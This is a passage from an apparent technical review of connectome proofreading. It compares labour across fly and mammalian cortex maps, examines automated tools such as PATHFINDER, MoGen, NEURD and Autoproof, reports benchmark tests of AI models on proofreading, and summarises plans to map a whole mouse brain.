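Even the percentages are not strictly comparable, because each map has its own synapse detector. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports 125 million synaptic connections in the male map, while FlyWire has 54.5 million synapses between proofread neurons. If the two figures count the same thing, the male map has more than twice as many usable synapses with only a fifth more neurons. The nerve cord accounts for some of the difference. But the 125 million are 40% of a total of about 310 million, and FlyWire's filtered set has only 130 million in total,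 so the male detector must also have found many more synapses. A detector that finds more of the faint synapses on loose twigs lowers a map's percentage without making the map less complete.

The maps also include different neurons. BANC and the male map lack the lamina, the outermost layer of the optic lobe, which contains thousands of small cells that FlyWire includes. Leaving out these cells raises the average time per neuron. Both maps follow neurons through the neck, where FlyWire cuts them off.

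The teams also measured labour differently. FlyWire's total is the number of edits multiplied by an average time, so it leaves out training and management. The team that mapped the male fly calculated its total from edit logs and records of assigned tasks. Differences of a few minutes per neuron between the three later maps therefore mean little.

None of the three later totals appears to include all the work of cell typing, which also exposes proofreading errors. Neuroanatomists examined every neuron in the male map as they classified it, and a badly reconstructed neuron stood out because it did not resemble others of its type. The later teams had the advantage of finished maps to compare their neurons with. Bates and colleagues took most of BANC's cell types from earlier connectomes and used poor matches to find neurons that needed more work.

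That comparison also required human judgement. After people reviewed the program's best match by shape for each BANC neuron, 47% of the final cell types differed from the program's. The team estimates that about 7% of its cell-type labels are still wrong after all the corrections, mostly because of incomplete proofreading.

### Labour and calendar time

Of the four maps, FlyWire took the least labour to proofread but the most calendar time. Gillet, Sayre and colleagues (2026) estimate that it took about five years, in *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects*. Dividing each project's labour by its duration gives the equivalent number of full-time proofreaders.

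| Map | Proofreading time | Full-time equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Hemibrain | about 2 years | 25 people |
| FlyWire | about 5 years | 7 people |
| BANC | about 3.5 years | 11 people |
| Male | 3 years | 15 people |

Hundreds of people worked on FlyWire, but together they did no more work than seven full-time proofreaders would have. Many were scientists who corrected a few neurons for their own research and then stopped. The editing system allows many people to work in parallel, but this shortens a project only if they work enough hours. FlyWire's 33 person-years of proofreading would have taken the hemibrain's 25 full-time proofreaders about 16 months.

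The male map took much longer than its three years of proofreading. Januszewski and Jain describe it as the result of a "decade-long partnership" between Google, Janelia and others. Google and Janelia also released the FAFB segmentation and the hemibrain during that decade, so they did not spend all of it on one fly. The proofreaders could not start on the whole nervous system at once, because the right half of the brain, the left half and the nerve cord became available one after another. The team repeated its main procedures on each.

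## A cubic millimetre of mouse and human cortex, 2016 to 2026

FlyWire's proofreaders spent about 28 minutes on each fly neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it takes about 40 hours, about 86 times as long, to proofread just the local axon branches of one pyramidal cell, the most common kind of excitatory neuron in mouse cortex. The teams that imaged the first cubic millimetres of mouse and human cortex have therefore corrected only a small fraction of the neurons in them.

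### Why cortex is harder than a fly brain

The fly brain is, if anything, more tightly packed than mouse cortex. Staffler and colleagues estimate that a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains at least 4 kilometres of axon, about 1 kilometre of dendrite, and 2 or 3 kilometres of spine necks. FlyWire's 149 metres of neurite fill 0.0175 cubic millimetres, or 8.5 kilometres per cubic millimetre.

In cortex, however, each neuron has far more of that length. The MICrONS volume measured about 0.93 cubic millimetres in the living mouse. Proofreaders have worked on about 65% of the slices, which contain 84,035 separated neurons, and this suggests nearly 130,000 in the whole volume. Zanichelli and colleagues use a rounder figure of 100,000. With 130,000 neurons and 5 kilometres per cubic millimetre, each neuron would have about 36 millimetres, or 34 times the fly average of 1.07 millimetres. This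 is only an average for the tissue, because many axons in the volume come from neurons elsewhere and many local axons leave it.

An error rate of one per 10 millimetres of neurite would leave 90% of fly neurons of average length free of errors, but only about 3% of neurons with 36 millimetres of neurite.

Excluding spine necks, about four fifths of the extra length is axon, which is harder to trace than dendrite. MICrONS Explorer's *Proofreading Strategies*, a guide on the project's website, explains that axons need more correction because they are thinner and take more winding paths. They also travel further, so many leave the imaged block before they end.

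### The first large dense map of cortex

The effect of the block's edges is clearest in a small volume. In *Dense connectomic reconstruction in layer 4 of the somatosensory cortex* (2019), Motta, Berning and colleagues tried to trace every neurite in a block of mouse cortex, not only those of chosen neurons. This dense reconstruction covered about 500,000 cubic micrometres (0.0005 cubic millimetres) of the region that processes touch from the whiskers, about 300 times the volume of earlier dense reconstructions of mammalian cortex.

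Software segmented the block, and a procedure called FocusEM then directed people to places that needed a decision. They spent about 4,000 hours reconstructing 1.8 metres of axon and 0.9 metres of dendrite. The team estimated that this was 10 to 25 times more efficient than earlier dense reconstructions.

The gain over the fastest hand tracing was much smaller. At the speeds students reached in webKnossos's flight mode, tracing the same length once would take about 1,600 hours, less than half the time FocusEM required. But a single tracing leaves many errors, and repeating it as often as webKnossos's developers did would take about 8,400 hours in total. Automatic segmentation and focused correction roughly halved that labour.

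Only 89 neurons had their cell bodies inside the block, and they accounted for 2.6% of the total length of neurite. Each had less than a millimetre of its branches in the block. The other 97% belonged to neurons whose cell bodies lay outside. The map therefore showed which pieces of axon formed synapses on which pieces of dendrite, but mostly not which neurons the pieces came from. Motta and colleagues could still use it to define types of neurite by their connections, and to put an upper limit on how much of the circuit could have been shaped by learning.

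At 4,000 hours per block, a full cubic millimetre would take 8 million hours, or 4,000 person-years. The MICrONS volume is more than 1,800 times the size of the block, and its proofreaders have concentrated on selected neurons.

### MICrONS: good dendrites, broken axons

The MICrONS team wanted to compare the wiring of neurons with their activity, so the project began with a living mouse. Researchers at Baylor genetically altered the mouse so that its excitatory neurons glowed when active. They recorded an estimated 75,909 neurons over 14 sessions while the mouse watched videos and could run on a treadmill. The Allen Institute then sliced and imaged the same piece of cortex, and Princeton aligned and segmented the images. The segmentation used affinities and agglomeration by mean affinity, on images downsampled from 4 to 8 nanometres per pixel to save space.

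The slices form two parts because the team had to retrim the block and change the knife during cutting. The segmentation treats the parts as two volumes, although a person can follow a neurite across the border. According to Bae and colleagues, all the proofreading up to September 2024 was in the larger part. About a third of the volume had therefore received no manual correction.

The software reconstructed dendrites well from the start. When the team compared dendrites before and after proofreading, 99% of the input synapses that the software had assigned to a cell were correct. MICrONS Explorer's *Proofreading and Data Quality* attributes this to dendrites being thick enough that the software seldom splits them, except at the tips and spines. Most of their merge errors attach a small piece of axon, which barely affects the list of inputs because the stray axon carries only output synapses.

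The same merge would ruin the neuron's list of outputs. Axons also have many more errors of both kinds, so the guide advises against trusting an axon's connections until someone has proofread it. Inhibitory axons were more complete than excitatory ones, probably because they are slightly thicker. Results were worse near the brain's surface and the white matter below the cortex, where the images have more defects. Proofreaders later worked on ten cells in the outermost layer but could not complete their axons because the segmentation there was too broken up.

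### What the corrections cost

NeuVue, a platform for organising proofreading, provides one of the few direct records of the labour on MICrONS. In an early tally, 44 proofreaders had spent 3,740 hours on the platform and made more than 40,000 edits, or at most 5.6 minutes per edit on average. Bae and colleagues' figure of 400 to 600 axon extensions a week implies a similar 4 to 6 minutes each, assuming a 40-hour week. FlyWire's edits averaged 79 seconds. Finding the next break in a long, thin axon probably takes most of the extra time.

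People made about 880,000 of the 1,046,656 edits recorded by September 2024. At five minutes per edit, this would have taken about 37 person-years, slightly more than the FlyWire Consortium spent on a whole fly brain. The actual time may be lower, since many of the edits were probably simpler than extending an axon. This work produced proofread axons for 1,433 neurons, but many of those axons were still incomplete.

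The segmentation saves less work on axons than one might expect. The longest excitatory axon in MICrONS is 18.9 millimetres long. A student in flight mode could trace that length once in about 12.5 hours, or six times in 75 hours. Proofreading a typical pyramidal axon, which is shorter than that, takes an estimated 40 hours. The comparison favours hand tracing, because the students worked on cleaner images.

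The segmentation saves more time on the receiving side of the synapses. At the speed of webKnossos's developers, marking the synapses on 18.9 millimetres of axon by hand and tracing each receiving structure back to its dendrite would take about another 77 hours. In MICrONS, software has already located the synapses and reconstructed most of the dendrites. With that work included, the segmentation makes the job up to about four times faster for a very long axon, and speeds it up less for a shorter one.

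About 1,700 neurons had proofread axons by January 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. MICrONS Explorer's *Data Release notes for the Cubic Millimeter (MM^3) Dataset* lists work on 250 more cells in April 2025 and on another 250 cells and axons in the following release. MICrONS Explorer's *Project Outcomes* lists 92 more cells in a later release. If none of these overlap, the total was about 2,300 by the end of 2025, or less than 3% of the neurons in the larger part of the volume. A release dated 27 June 2026 includes more proofread cells, but its notes give no new total (MICrONS Explorer, 2026).

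At 250 axons a quarter, proofreading the remaining neurons would take about 80 years. That pace depends on funding, since much of the recent work comes from a programme funded by the US National Institutes of Health in which researchers request the cells they need. More proofreaders could finish sooner, but at 40 hours per axon, the larger part alone would still take about 1,700 person-years. Even a finished map would not identify the neurons outside the volume whose axons enter it.

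### H01: a slab of human cortex

The human volume, called H01, came from the left temporal lobe of an epilepsy patient at Massachusetts General Hospital. Surgeons removed the healthy cortex to reach the deeper source of the patient's seizures. The tissue went to Jeff Lichtman's laboratory at Harvard, which worked with Google on the reconstruction.

*A Browsable Petascale Reconstruction of the Human Cortex* (Blakely and Januszewski, 2021) describes how the laboratory cut the tissue into about 5,300 slices, each 30 nanometres thick, and imaged them with a microscope that scans 61 electron beams at once. Imaging took 326 days and produced 225 million pictures, totalling 1.4 petabytes. Google aligned the pictures and segmented the volume with flood-filling networks.

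The human volume, H01, holds about 57,000 cells, including 16,000 neurons and 32,000 glia, the brain's supporting cells (Jain, 2024, *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*). The software detected about 150 million synapses in it. H01 is slightly larger than the MICrONS volume but contains only about an eighth as many neurons, because cell bodies are much further apart in human cortex.

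H01 is a thin slab that spans all six layers of the cortex, about 3 millimetres wide and 0.16 millimetres thick, though it is usually called a cubic millimetre. The larger part of MICrONS is more than three times as thick, which *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex* describes as enough to contain a typical neuron's whole dendritic tree. In H01, many dendrites as well as axons must extend beyond the slab.

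The 2021 release included 104 proofread cells. Neither of Google's accounts reports how many hours the proofreading took. A proofreader can stop wherever a branch leaves the slab, so even if each cell took only a few hours, that would not mean human neurons are easier to proofread than mouse neurons.

In 2024 Google opened H01 to outside proofreaders through CAVE, the editing system used for FlyWire and MICrONS. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still reported that about 100 of its neurons, or less than 1%, had been proofread. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 716,000 expert proofreading decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly. It also suggests that proofreading of human tissue is far behind that of mouse. The test portion contains 42,973 examples from mouse and 5,411 from human, according to *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse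 and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (2026). Only 60 of the human examples concern merge errors. These figures include comparison cases where the segmentation was correct, so they do not give the number of repairs.

H01's main discoveries did not depend on complete neurons. About 96.5% of the contacts between an axon and a target cell had only one synapse, but a few pairs of neurons shared more than 50. A person can check these rare pairs directly in the images. The deepest layer contains triangular neurons with one especially large dendrite near the base, and in 77% of those studied, this dendrite leaned in one of two mirror-image directions. The lean is visible from just the cell body and the start of the dendrite. Jain cautions that the patient's epilepsy or medication could have caused some of the unusual features, though the tissue looked healthy under a light microscope.

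### What "mapped" means for each volume

| Volume | Size (cubic millimetres) | Neurons with cell bodies inside | What people have corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motta and colleagues, mouse | 0.0005 | 89 | Selected places throughout the block |
| MICrONS, mouse | 0.93 | nearly 130,000 | Axons of about 2,300 neurons by the end of 2025, and dendrites of many others |
| H01, human | about 1 | about 16,000 | About 100 neurons |

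For the two large volumes, "mapped" means that software has divided almost all the tissue into pieces of cell and located most of the synapses, not that anyone can look up which neurons a given neuron connects to. In MICrONS, the software usually identifies the receiving neuron correctly, but the sender is unknown until someone proofreads its axon. In the fly map, by contrast, most of the unattached synaptic sites are on the receiving side.

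A connectome can be written as a table with one row for each sending neuron and one column for each receiving neuron. MICrONS dendrites are already well reconstructed, so proofreading one axon fills most of its row. Between 60% and 95% of a proofread axon's outputs lead to a known cell body, depending on the neuron's type and location. If the 2,300 proofread axons average 2,000 outputs each, they account for about 4.6 million of the 337 million synapses in the larger part, or 1.4%.

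Some axons need even less work. The project calls an axon "clean" if proofreaders have removed all its merge errors, and "extended" if they have also followed its branches as far as the images allow. The synapses assigned to a clean axon belong to it, but others are missing. Suppose the reconstruction of such an axon includes 300 of its 1,500 synapses, and 60 of those 300 are on inhibitory neurons. If the 300 are a fair sample, the true share of inhibitory targets is probably between 15% and 25%, which is precise enough for many questions. But if the axon makes only one synapse on some particular neuron, there is an 80% chance that this connection is missing. The sample also may not be fair, because the reconstructed branches are often those nearest the cell body.

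Researchers have therefore mostly used MICrONS to study how types of neurons connect. One group examined a column 100 micrometres square that runs through all the layers and contains more than 1,300 neurons. Proofreaders corrected the dendrites of all these neurons and the axons of the inhibitory ones. They traced these axons into every major region the axons reached, but not to every tip. This was enough to show that different inhibitory cells favour different types of target.

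Another study, *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used the recordings from the living mouse. Proofreaders fully corrected the axons of 84 neurons. For 64 others, they extended only the branches that ran from higher visual areas back to the primary visual cortex. A program called NEURD had already cleaned the receiving neurons' dendrites, so proofreaders did not correct them by hand. With only 148 sending neurons, the researchers found that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other, both within and between visual areas. Earlier work had found this pattern on a smaller scale.

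In both studies, proofreaders chose neurons to suit particular projects rather than at random, so an average over all the corrected axons would not describe the cortex as a whole.

Most longer routes through the circuit can't be traced. If a proofread axon contacts 1,000 neurons in the larger part of the volume, and corrected axons are spread evenly, only about 27 of those neurons will have a corrected axon. The map would show where the signal could go next for fewer than 3% of the neurons it reaches first. A simulation of the cortex also needs those later connections.

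## Automating the proofreading, 2019 to 2026

At about 40 hours per axon, people cannot realistically correct every axon in the MICrONS volume, so researchers have tried to automate the corrections.

### Judging shapes instead of voxels

A segmentation network labels voxels from a small window of the image, which was about a third of a micrometre across in the first flood-filling network. Proofreaders look at much more of the cell. If an axon doubles back on itself, or a thick dendrite abruptly becomes a thread, they suspect a merge error before checking the images. Similarly, programs for automatic proofreading take finished pieces of neuron and estimate whether they form a plausible cell.

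The image volume of the male fly contains 160 trillion voxels but only about 90 million segments, according to *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025). A program that works on segments instead of voxels therefore has far fewer decisions to make and can use much more computing for each one.

Shape can also settle cases where the boundary between two pieces isn't enough to decide whether they belong together. In the earlier example of five fragments in a row, a badly stained membrane gave a false contact a higher score than a true one, so no threshold could get both right. The false join might produce an axon with an unnatural right-angled junction, while the correct join would produce a smooth branch.

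*ConnectomeBench* lists several earlier attempts. In 2017 a system called guided proofreading used a convolutional network to suggest joins and cuts for a person to approve. RoboEM, published in 2024, steers along an axon through the images, much as students did by hand in webKnossos's flight mode.

### How PATHFINDER assembles an axon

Researchers at Google and Janelia introduced PATHFINDER, a system for reconstructing neurons, in 2025. Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues (2026), in *MoGen*, describe its main steps:

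1. Flood-filling networks segment the volume, leaving each neuron in many pieces.
2. The program identifies possible ways to join neighbouring pieces.
3. A classifier called SHAPE scores the result of each possible join. It works on a point cloud, a set of points scattered over the surface of the joined piece, and looks at a region 10 micrometres in radius.
4. The program searches through combinations of joins for the best overall reconstruction. It treats any shape that scores below a chosen threshold as implausible.

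Point clouds suit neurons because a neuron spans a large region but fills very little of it. A block of voxels big enough to hold a long stretch of axon would contain mostly other cells.

SHAPE learns from plausible examples, which are axon fragments that people have proofread, and implausible ones, which the team makes by fusing pieces of two different neurites.

The developers tested PATHFINDER on a block of mouse cortex in which people had already proofread every neurite. The images came from a method that combines ion beam milling with a multi-beam electron microscope. The developers trained SHAPE on 1,795 axons from the block and used another 263 for validation. They report that PATHFINDER made about a tenth as many errors in axons as the previous best method.

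Rieger and colleagues counted 0.79 errors per millimetre of axon in their own run of the system, combining splits and merges at the threshold that gave the lowest total. At that rate, the longest excitatory axon in MICrONS, at 18.9 millimetres, would have about 15 errors. MICrONS proofreaders make 100 to 1,000 edits to extend one axon, although some of the difference may come from the microscopes used. Even at 0.79 errors per millimetre, only about one in three million axons of that length would have no errors, so people would still have to check nearly all of them.

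### Where the figure of 84 comes from

PATHFINDER's developers also report that it improves proofreading throughput by "up to 84×" relative to earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain. This is a projection, since nobody has proofread a whole mouse brain.

The baseline appears to be a 2023 report for Wellcome by Gregory Jefferis and colleagues. Rieger and colleagues, who say they follow the PATHFINDER team's method, divide the report's lower estimate of 300,000 person-years by 84. The comparison is therefore with a forecast of how long the work would take, not with the measured time proofreaders took to correct the same block by an older method.

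The measured fall in errors explains only part of the gain. If every error took the same time to fix, a tenth as many errors would mean about a tenth of the labour, which leaves a factor of about eight unexplained. The forecast may have assumed a worse segmentation than the one PATHFINDER was compared with, or the errors that take longest to fix may have fallen the most.

The projected 84-fold gain also seems optimistic given how little time it allows per error. It would reduce 300,000 person-years of work to about 7.1 million hours. If the whole brain had as much axon per cubic millimetre as the cortex, it would contain about 2,000 kilometres of axon and, at 0.79 errors per millimetre, 1.6 billion errors. Proofreaders would have about 16 seconds for each. FlyWire's edits took an average of 79 seconds, and extending an axon in MICrONS takes four to six minutes per edit. To achieve the gain,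 proofreaders would have to work about five times as fast as FlyWire's or leave most of the errors uncorrected.

### Training on artificial neurons

The number of proofread examples available for training limits PATHFINDER's accuracy. MoGen (Neuronal Morphology Generation) is a neural network that produces artificial examples by turning a random cloud of 8,192 points into the shape of a neuron fragment.

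During training, the program takes a random cloud x₀ and a real fragment x₁ and mixes them:

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the real fragment. The network takes the mixture as input and learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction in which each point should move. To make a new fragment, the program starts with random points and moves them in 100 small steps. The first designs left some points detached from the neurite, so the team gave the network the relative positions of each point's 16 nearest neighbours.

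The team generated 126 million implausible fragments and used them to replace 10% of the implausible examples in SHAPE's training data. It did not add artificial plausible fragments, because a flaw in one would train SHAPE to accept a bad shape, while a flawed example of a bad merge is usually still a bad merge.

Errors fell by 4.4%, from 0.7947 to 0.7595 per millimetre. In *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, Januszewski and Rieger (2026) attribute most of the gain to fewer merge errors. For axons 18.9 millimetres long, the improvement would remove two errors from every three axons. Using more artificial data did not help. SHAPE's F-score rose from 93.9% with only real examples to 94.6% with the 10% mixture, but fell to 93.7% when half the implausible examples were artificial.

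The 4.4% is less certain for two reasons. The full search takes so much computing that the team ran it with only the median of the three copies of SHAPE trained for each setting, so some of the difference could be due to chance. It is also unclear which axons the team counted. Januszewski and Rieger say the errors came from reserved axons, but the paper describes a reconstruction of all the axons in the volume, which would include those used for training.

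Rieger and colleagues estimate that MoGen would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a whole mouse brain, nearly five times the labour that FlyWire took. The calculation is 300,000 ÷ 84 × 4.4%, so the estimate is subject to the uncertainty in both of the earlier numbers. If PATHFINDER improved throughput by a factor of only 20 instead of 84, MoGen's estimated saving would rise to 660 person-years, because more work would remain for it to reduce. The 4.4% is therefore a better measure of what MoGen adds.

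### Rules for removing merge errors

NEURD is a program that cleans up reconstructed neurons using rules that people wrote. Celii, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025) describe it in *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics*. It starts from a neuron's mesh, the three-dimensional surface of the segmented object. The program removes attached glia, finds the cell body and reduces the branches to a tree, with the cell body as the root and each stretch of neurite between two branch points as a node. It records features of each stretch, such as its width, its synapses and the angle at which it branches off.

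The rules detect patterns common at merge errors, such as a sudden change in width along a dendrite or an axon branch that turns sharply back towards the cell body. When a rule identifies an error, NEURD cuts the branch there and returns everything beyond the cut to the pool of unattached fragments. It does not search for the neuron that the branch belongs to, so a correct edit removes false connections from one neuron without restoring them to another. NEURD also does not repair splits.

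Celii and colleagues tested NEURD on the mouse cortex of MICrONS and the human cortex of H01 by comparing the synapses on its corrected neurons with those on manually proofread neurons. Precision rose substantially, especially for axons, where the raw segmentation had many false synapses. Recall fell because NEURD also removed some real branches. A mistaken cut near the cell body is particularly harmful because it discards every synapse further along the branch.

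This tradeoff is worthwhile for many studies because merge errors do so much damage. But proofreading an axon takes more than removing merge errors, so *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* used NEURD only on dendrites.

Hand-written rules may also miss errors they were not designed for. *ConnectomeBench* tested NEURD on its own set of merge errors. NEURD needs a cell body in the segment, which left only 14 usable examples, and it identified none of the errors correctly. Fourteen examples are too few to estimate NEURD's accuracy, but the cell-body requirement shows how narrow the conditions for using it can be.

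### Learning from past corrections

When a proofreader accepts or rejects a proposed join, the decision can also serve as a training example. Gary Huang and colleagues at Janelia used 40,000 such decisions from the male fly to train Autoproof, and kept another 20,000 for testing.

Autoproof's main network takes as input a cube of the image about a micrometre wide, masks marking the two segments, and the locations of detected synapses. Proofreaders had noticed that a neuron's true endings are often at synapses, so a segment that ends without one nearby may have been cut off by mistake. A second program assesses the shapes of the two segments over a region nearly ten micrometres wide. A third compares their connections, because two segments of one neuron should tend to share partners.

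Adding the other two networks to the image network improved accuracy only slightly. This suggests that the images around a proposed join in fly tissue contain most of the evidence needed to judge it.

About 4,000 of the 20,000 test cases were true joins. At the setting that Huang and colleagues highlight, Autoproof would propose about 4,000 joins, and about 3,600 of them would be correct. A person could check just those proposals and find 90% of the true joins with 20% of the work. The test had the same proportion of true joins as the proofreaders' real workload, which makes the estimate more convincing. But the test covers only the quickest kind of proofreading, in which the software has already found two candidate pieces and a person decides whether to join them.

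The team then used the image network to compare about a million loose fragments, each with between 10 and 100 synaptic sites, with the proofread neurons that touched them. Two proofreaders checked a sample of 2,000 proposed joins, and the team chose a threshold at which it expected fewer than 3% to be wrong. The team accepted 200,000 joins without further checking, so up to 6,000 of them may be errors.

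These joins attached 309,000 T-bars and 2.4 million receiving sites, and raised the share of synapses with both neurons identified by 1.3 percentage points. They probably did little to shorten the proofreading, despite the estimated saving of 4 person-years, because people would not otherwise have examined these fragments.

*Probe-EM* (July 2026) describes a system that checks proposed joins without task-specific training and shows them to a proofreader in an interactive viewer. The paper reports that the system cut manual proofreading time by 33.4% on one dataset, making proofreading about 1.5 times as fast.

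### Testing general AI models

If a general-purpose AI model could proofread from written instructions, no one would have to train a new network for each volume. *ConnectomeBench* tested general-purpose models on proofreading in 2025, using data from MICrONS and FlyWire. It gave the models pictures of the reconstructed pieces from the top, side and front, but not the EM images.

The first task was to classify each segment, for example as a single neuron, several merged neurons or a loose nucleus. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82% on mouse segments, where guessing would score 25%. The best score on fly segments was 53%, compared with 20% for guessing.

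The other two tasks were to judge possible joins and to detect merge errors. Each had a yes-or-no version and a version with two options to compare. OpenAI's o4-mini scored best among the language models on all of them. The ResNet-50 in the table is a standard image network that the team trained for each task.

| Task | Tissue | o4-mini | People | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should these pieces be joined? | Fly | 75% | 84% | 72% |
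| | Mouse | 79% | 90% | 67% |
| Which of two joins is right? | Fly | 83% | 90% | 72% |
| | Mouse | 85% | 92% | 69% |
| Does this piece contain a merge error? | Fly | 63% | 74% | 77% |
| | Mouse | 62% | 80% | 80% |
| Which of two pieces contains one? | Fly | 74% | 84% | 57% |
| | Mouse | 70% | 80% | 54% |

Some of the models' mistakes were easy to correct. The researchers read o4-mini's explanations and found, for example, that it rejected joins across large gaps, although missing slices often cause such gaps. Adding seven hints to the instructions raised its score on the first question from 68% to 79% for mouse and from 63% to 75% for fly.

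The human scores are low partly because people also had to judge from still pictures. The correct answers came from the recorded decisions of proofreaders who could rotate the cell and inspect the images. People rated only about 50 examples per condition, so their true accuracy on fly merge errors, measured at 74%, could plausibly be between 62% and 86%.

Newer models did not close the gap. In September 2026, *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* reported tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on EM slices, where guessing would score 50%. Without examples, the best scores on split errors were 73% for mouse and 65% for fly. On merge errors, the best scores were 68% for mouse and 57% for fly. Four worked examples raised the best scores on splits to 76% for mouse and 74% for fly. These results are not directly comparable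 with those of *ConnectomeBench* because the images and test cases differed.

### A specialised model reaches human accuracy

Training on proofreading decisions made a much larger difference. Brown and colleagues trained a Vision Transformer on ConnectomeBench2, their collection of expert decisions from four species. This type of network divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. Theirs uses both the shape of the pieces and the EM images. They report that it matches human accuracy across the four species, both at correcting splits and at identifying merges.

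A version that used only the EM images scored 94.2% on splits and 91.1% on merges. The September 2026 study found that smaller general models could do about as well after training on the same data. Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, scored 95.0% on splits and 90.9% on merges. The general models had therefore been limited mostly by a lack of relevant training.

The dataset includes difficult negative examples. According to Brown and colleagues' notes to an earlier release, those for splits include pieces lying next to the correct partner and pairs of different neurons that meet at a synapse, and those for merges include real branch points in proofread neurons. The team divided each volume into cubes 50 micrometres wide and assigned whole cubes to training or testing, so the model could not score well by memorising nearby tissue.

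A model that scores well on such a test may still raise too many false alarms to proofread a volume alone. Suppose it checks 10,000 branch points, of which 100 are merge errors, and is right about 91% of both the errors and the real branches. It would find 91 of the errors but also flag 891 real branches, so more than nine in ten of its warnings would be false. The true proportion of errors varies between volumes, but a detector used on every branch point needs a far lower false-alarm rate than one used on selected cases.

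The tests also give the model a location to judge, whereas a proofreader usually has to find the error first.

### Calibration and unfamiliar tissue

A model and people can share the proofreading if the model's confidence is reliable. When a model is well calibrated, about 99% of the joins it rates as 99% likely to be right are right. The software could then accept these joins automatically and send the doubtful ones to a person.

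Suppose a model gives each of 600,000 joins a 99% chance of being right. If it is well calibrated, accepting them all would introduce about 6,000 merge errors. If only 90% of such joins are right in a new volume, accepting them would introduce 60,000, even though the model's scores would be the same.

Brown and colleagues found that their model was well calibrated on data like its training data, but that both calibration and accuracy could decline on unfamiliar data. They could predict where this would happen by measuring how much the new examples differed from the training examples. A project could use such a measure to tell when to check more of the model's decisions before accepting any automatically.

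The September 2026 study trained models on mouse and fly tissue and tested them on human and zebrafish tissue to measure how much accuracy fell. ConvNeXt-Tiny, in the table, is a small image network.

| Task and model | Mouse | Fly | Human (unseen) | Zebrafish (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 94.9% | 90.1% | 85.4% | 89.3% |
| Splits, Gemma 4 12B | 92.5% | 85.2% | 79.4% | 85.4% |
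| Merges, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 85.9% | 79.7% | 66.9% | 74.7% |
| Merges, Gemma 4 12B | 83.4% | 74.5% | 77.3% | 82.7% |

ConvNeXt-Tiny made nearly three times as many errors on human splits as on mouse splits. On human merges it was wrong about a third of the time, where guessing would be wrong half the time. Gemma did better on merges, possibly because it had already been trained on a wide range of images and text and so depended less on the look of one volume. But the merge results may come from few cases, since the dataset's test set has only 60 human merge cases and 54 from zebrafish. If the study used only those, the ten-point gap between the two models on human tissue is about six cases.

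A reliable model would also help most with human tissue, because people have proofread so little of it. Brown and colleagues report that two techniques could reduce the number of labels needed for a new species or brain region: training the model on other connectomics data first, and choosing the most informative examples for people to label.

### Protein barcodes

Labeling neurons before imaging can also reduce errors by making them easier to tell apart. PRISM, from the research group E11 Bio and its partners, gives each neuron a random combination of proteins that spread throughout the cell. A program can then use the combination as a barcode. If two touching pieces have different barcodes, they probably belong to different neurons, even where the boundary between them is faint.

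*E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in the mouse hippocampus, a region involved in memory. The team designed 18 proteins and packaged the gene for each in a separate virus. After they injected the viruses into the brain, several infected each neuron at random, and the neuron made the corresponding proteins. The team then expanded the tissue fivefold and imaged it with a light microscope in seven rounds, staining up to six targets each time.

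Eighteen proteins that can each be present or absent allow 262,143 combinations, not counting the one with no proteins. The useful number is smaller because each protein appeared in only about 20% of cells. If the proteins are independent, the chance that two cells match on one of them is 0.2² + 0.8², or 0.68, and the chance that they match on all 18 is 0.68¹⁸, or about one in 1,000. In the test, 80% of cells had a unique barcode. Doubling the number of proteins to 36 would reduce the chance of a match to about one in a million.

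The segmentation program first used the barcodes alongside the usual image features to find boundaries, which let it trace four times as far before making an error as it could with a single protein in greyscale. A second program then joined nearby pieces with matching barcodes, which roughly doubled the distance again, for a total gain of about eightfold.

The second stage can rejoin a neurite across a gap in the tissue, where a method that relies on continuous images has nothing to follow. It occasionally joins two neurons that happen to share a barcode. To limit such merges, the program compares only pieces that are close together.

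The eightfold gain applies only to neurons that the viruses had labelled, in a volume of 0.01 cubic millimetres. It was measured against a greyscale version of the same light-microscope images, so it does not show whether PRISM is more accurate than PATHFINDER on EM images. PRISM's voxels measured 35 by 35 by 80 nanometres, well above the 18-nanometre limit that Collins and colleagues use for tracing all the neurites in a tissue. PRISM located about 9 million synapses by staining their proteins, but a connectome must also include the axons that carry no barcode.

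Payne and colleagues propose adding a stain that shows the structure of every cell, which would extend the method to complete connectomes. They also suggest combining the barcodes with programs that judge a neuron's shape, such as PATHFINDER. The two could complement each other, because neurons that share a barcode may still form an implausible shape when joined.

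## Plans for a whole mouse brain, 2020 to 2026

A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, more than 500 times the size of the MICrONS volume. US funders were considering mapping a whole one before the first cubic-millimetre maps were finished. In 2021 the NIH BRAIN Initiative, a government research programme, held workshops on mapping whole mammalian brains. That March the Simons Foundation (2021) described the case for a central hub like the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, with many electron microscopes and a large computing centre.

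Later plans mostly start from the 2023 Wellcome report.

### The 2023 estimate

According to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the report estimated that imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could take up to 17 years. *Scaling up connectomics*, a summary of the report by the charity Wellcome, estimates that proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. It recommends a mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years, with a handful of centres doing the imaging and many more laboratories sharing the later work.

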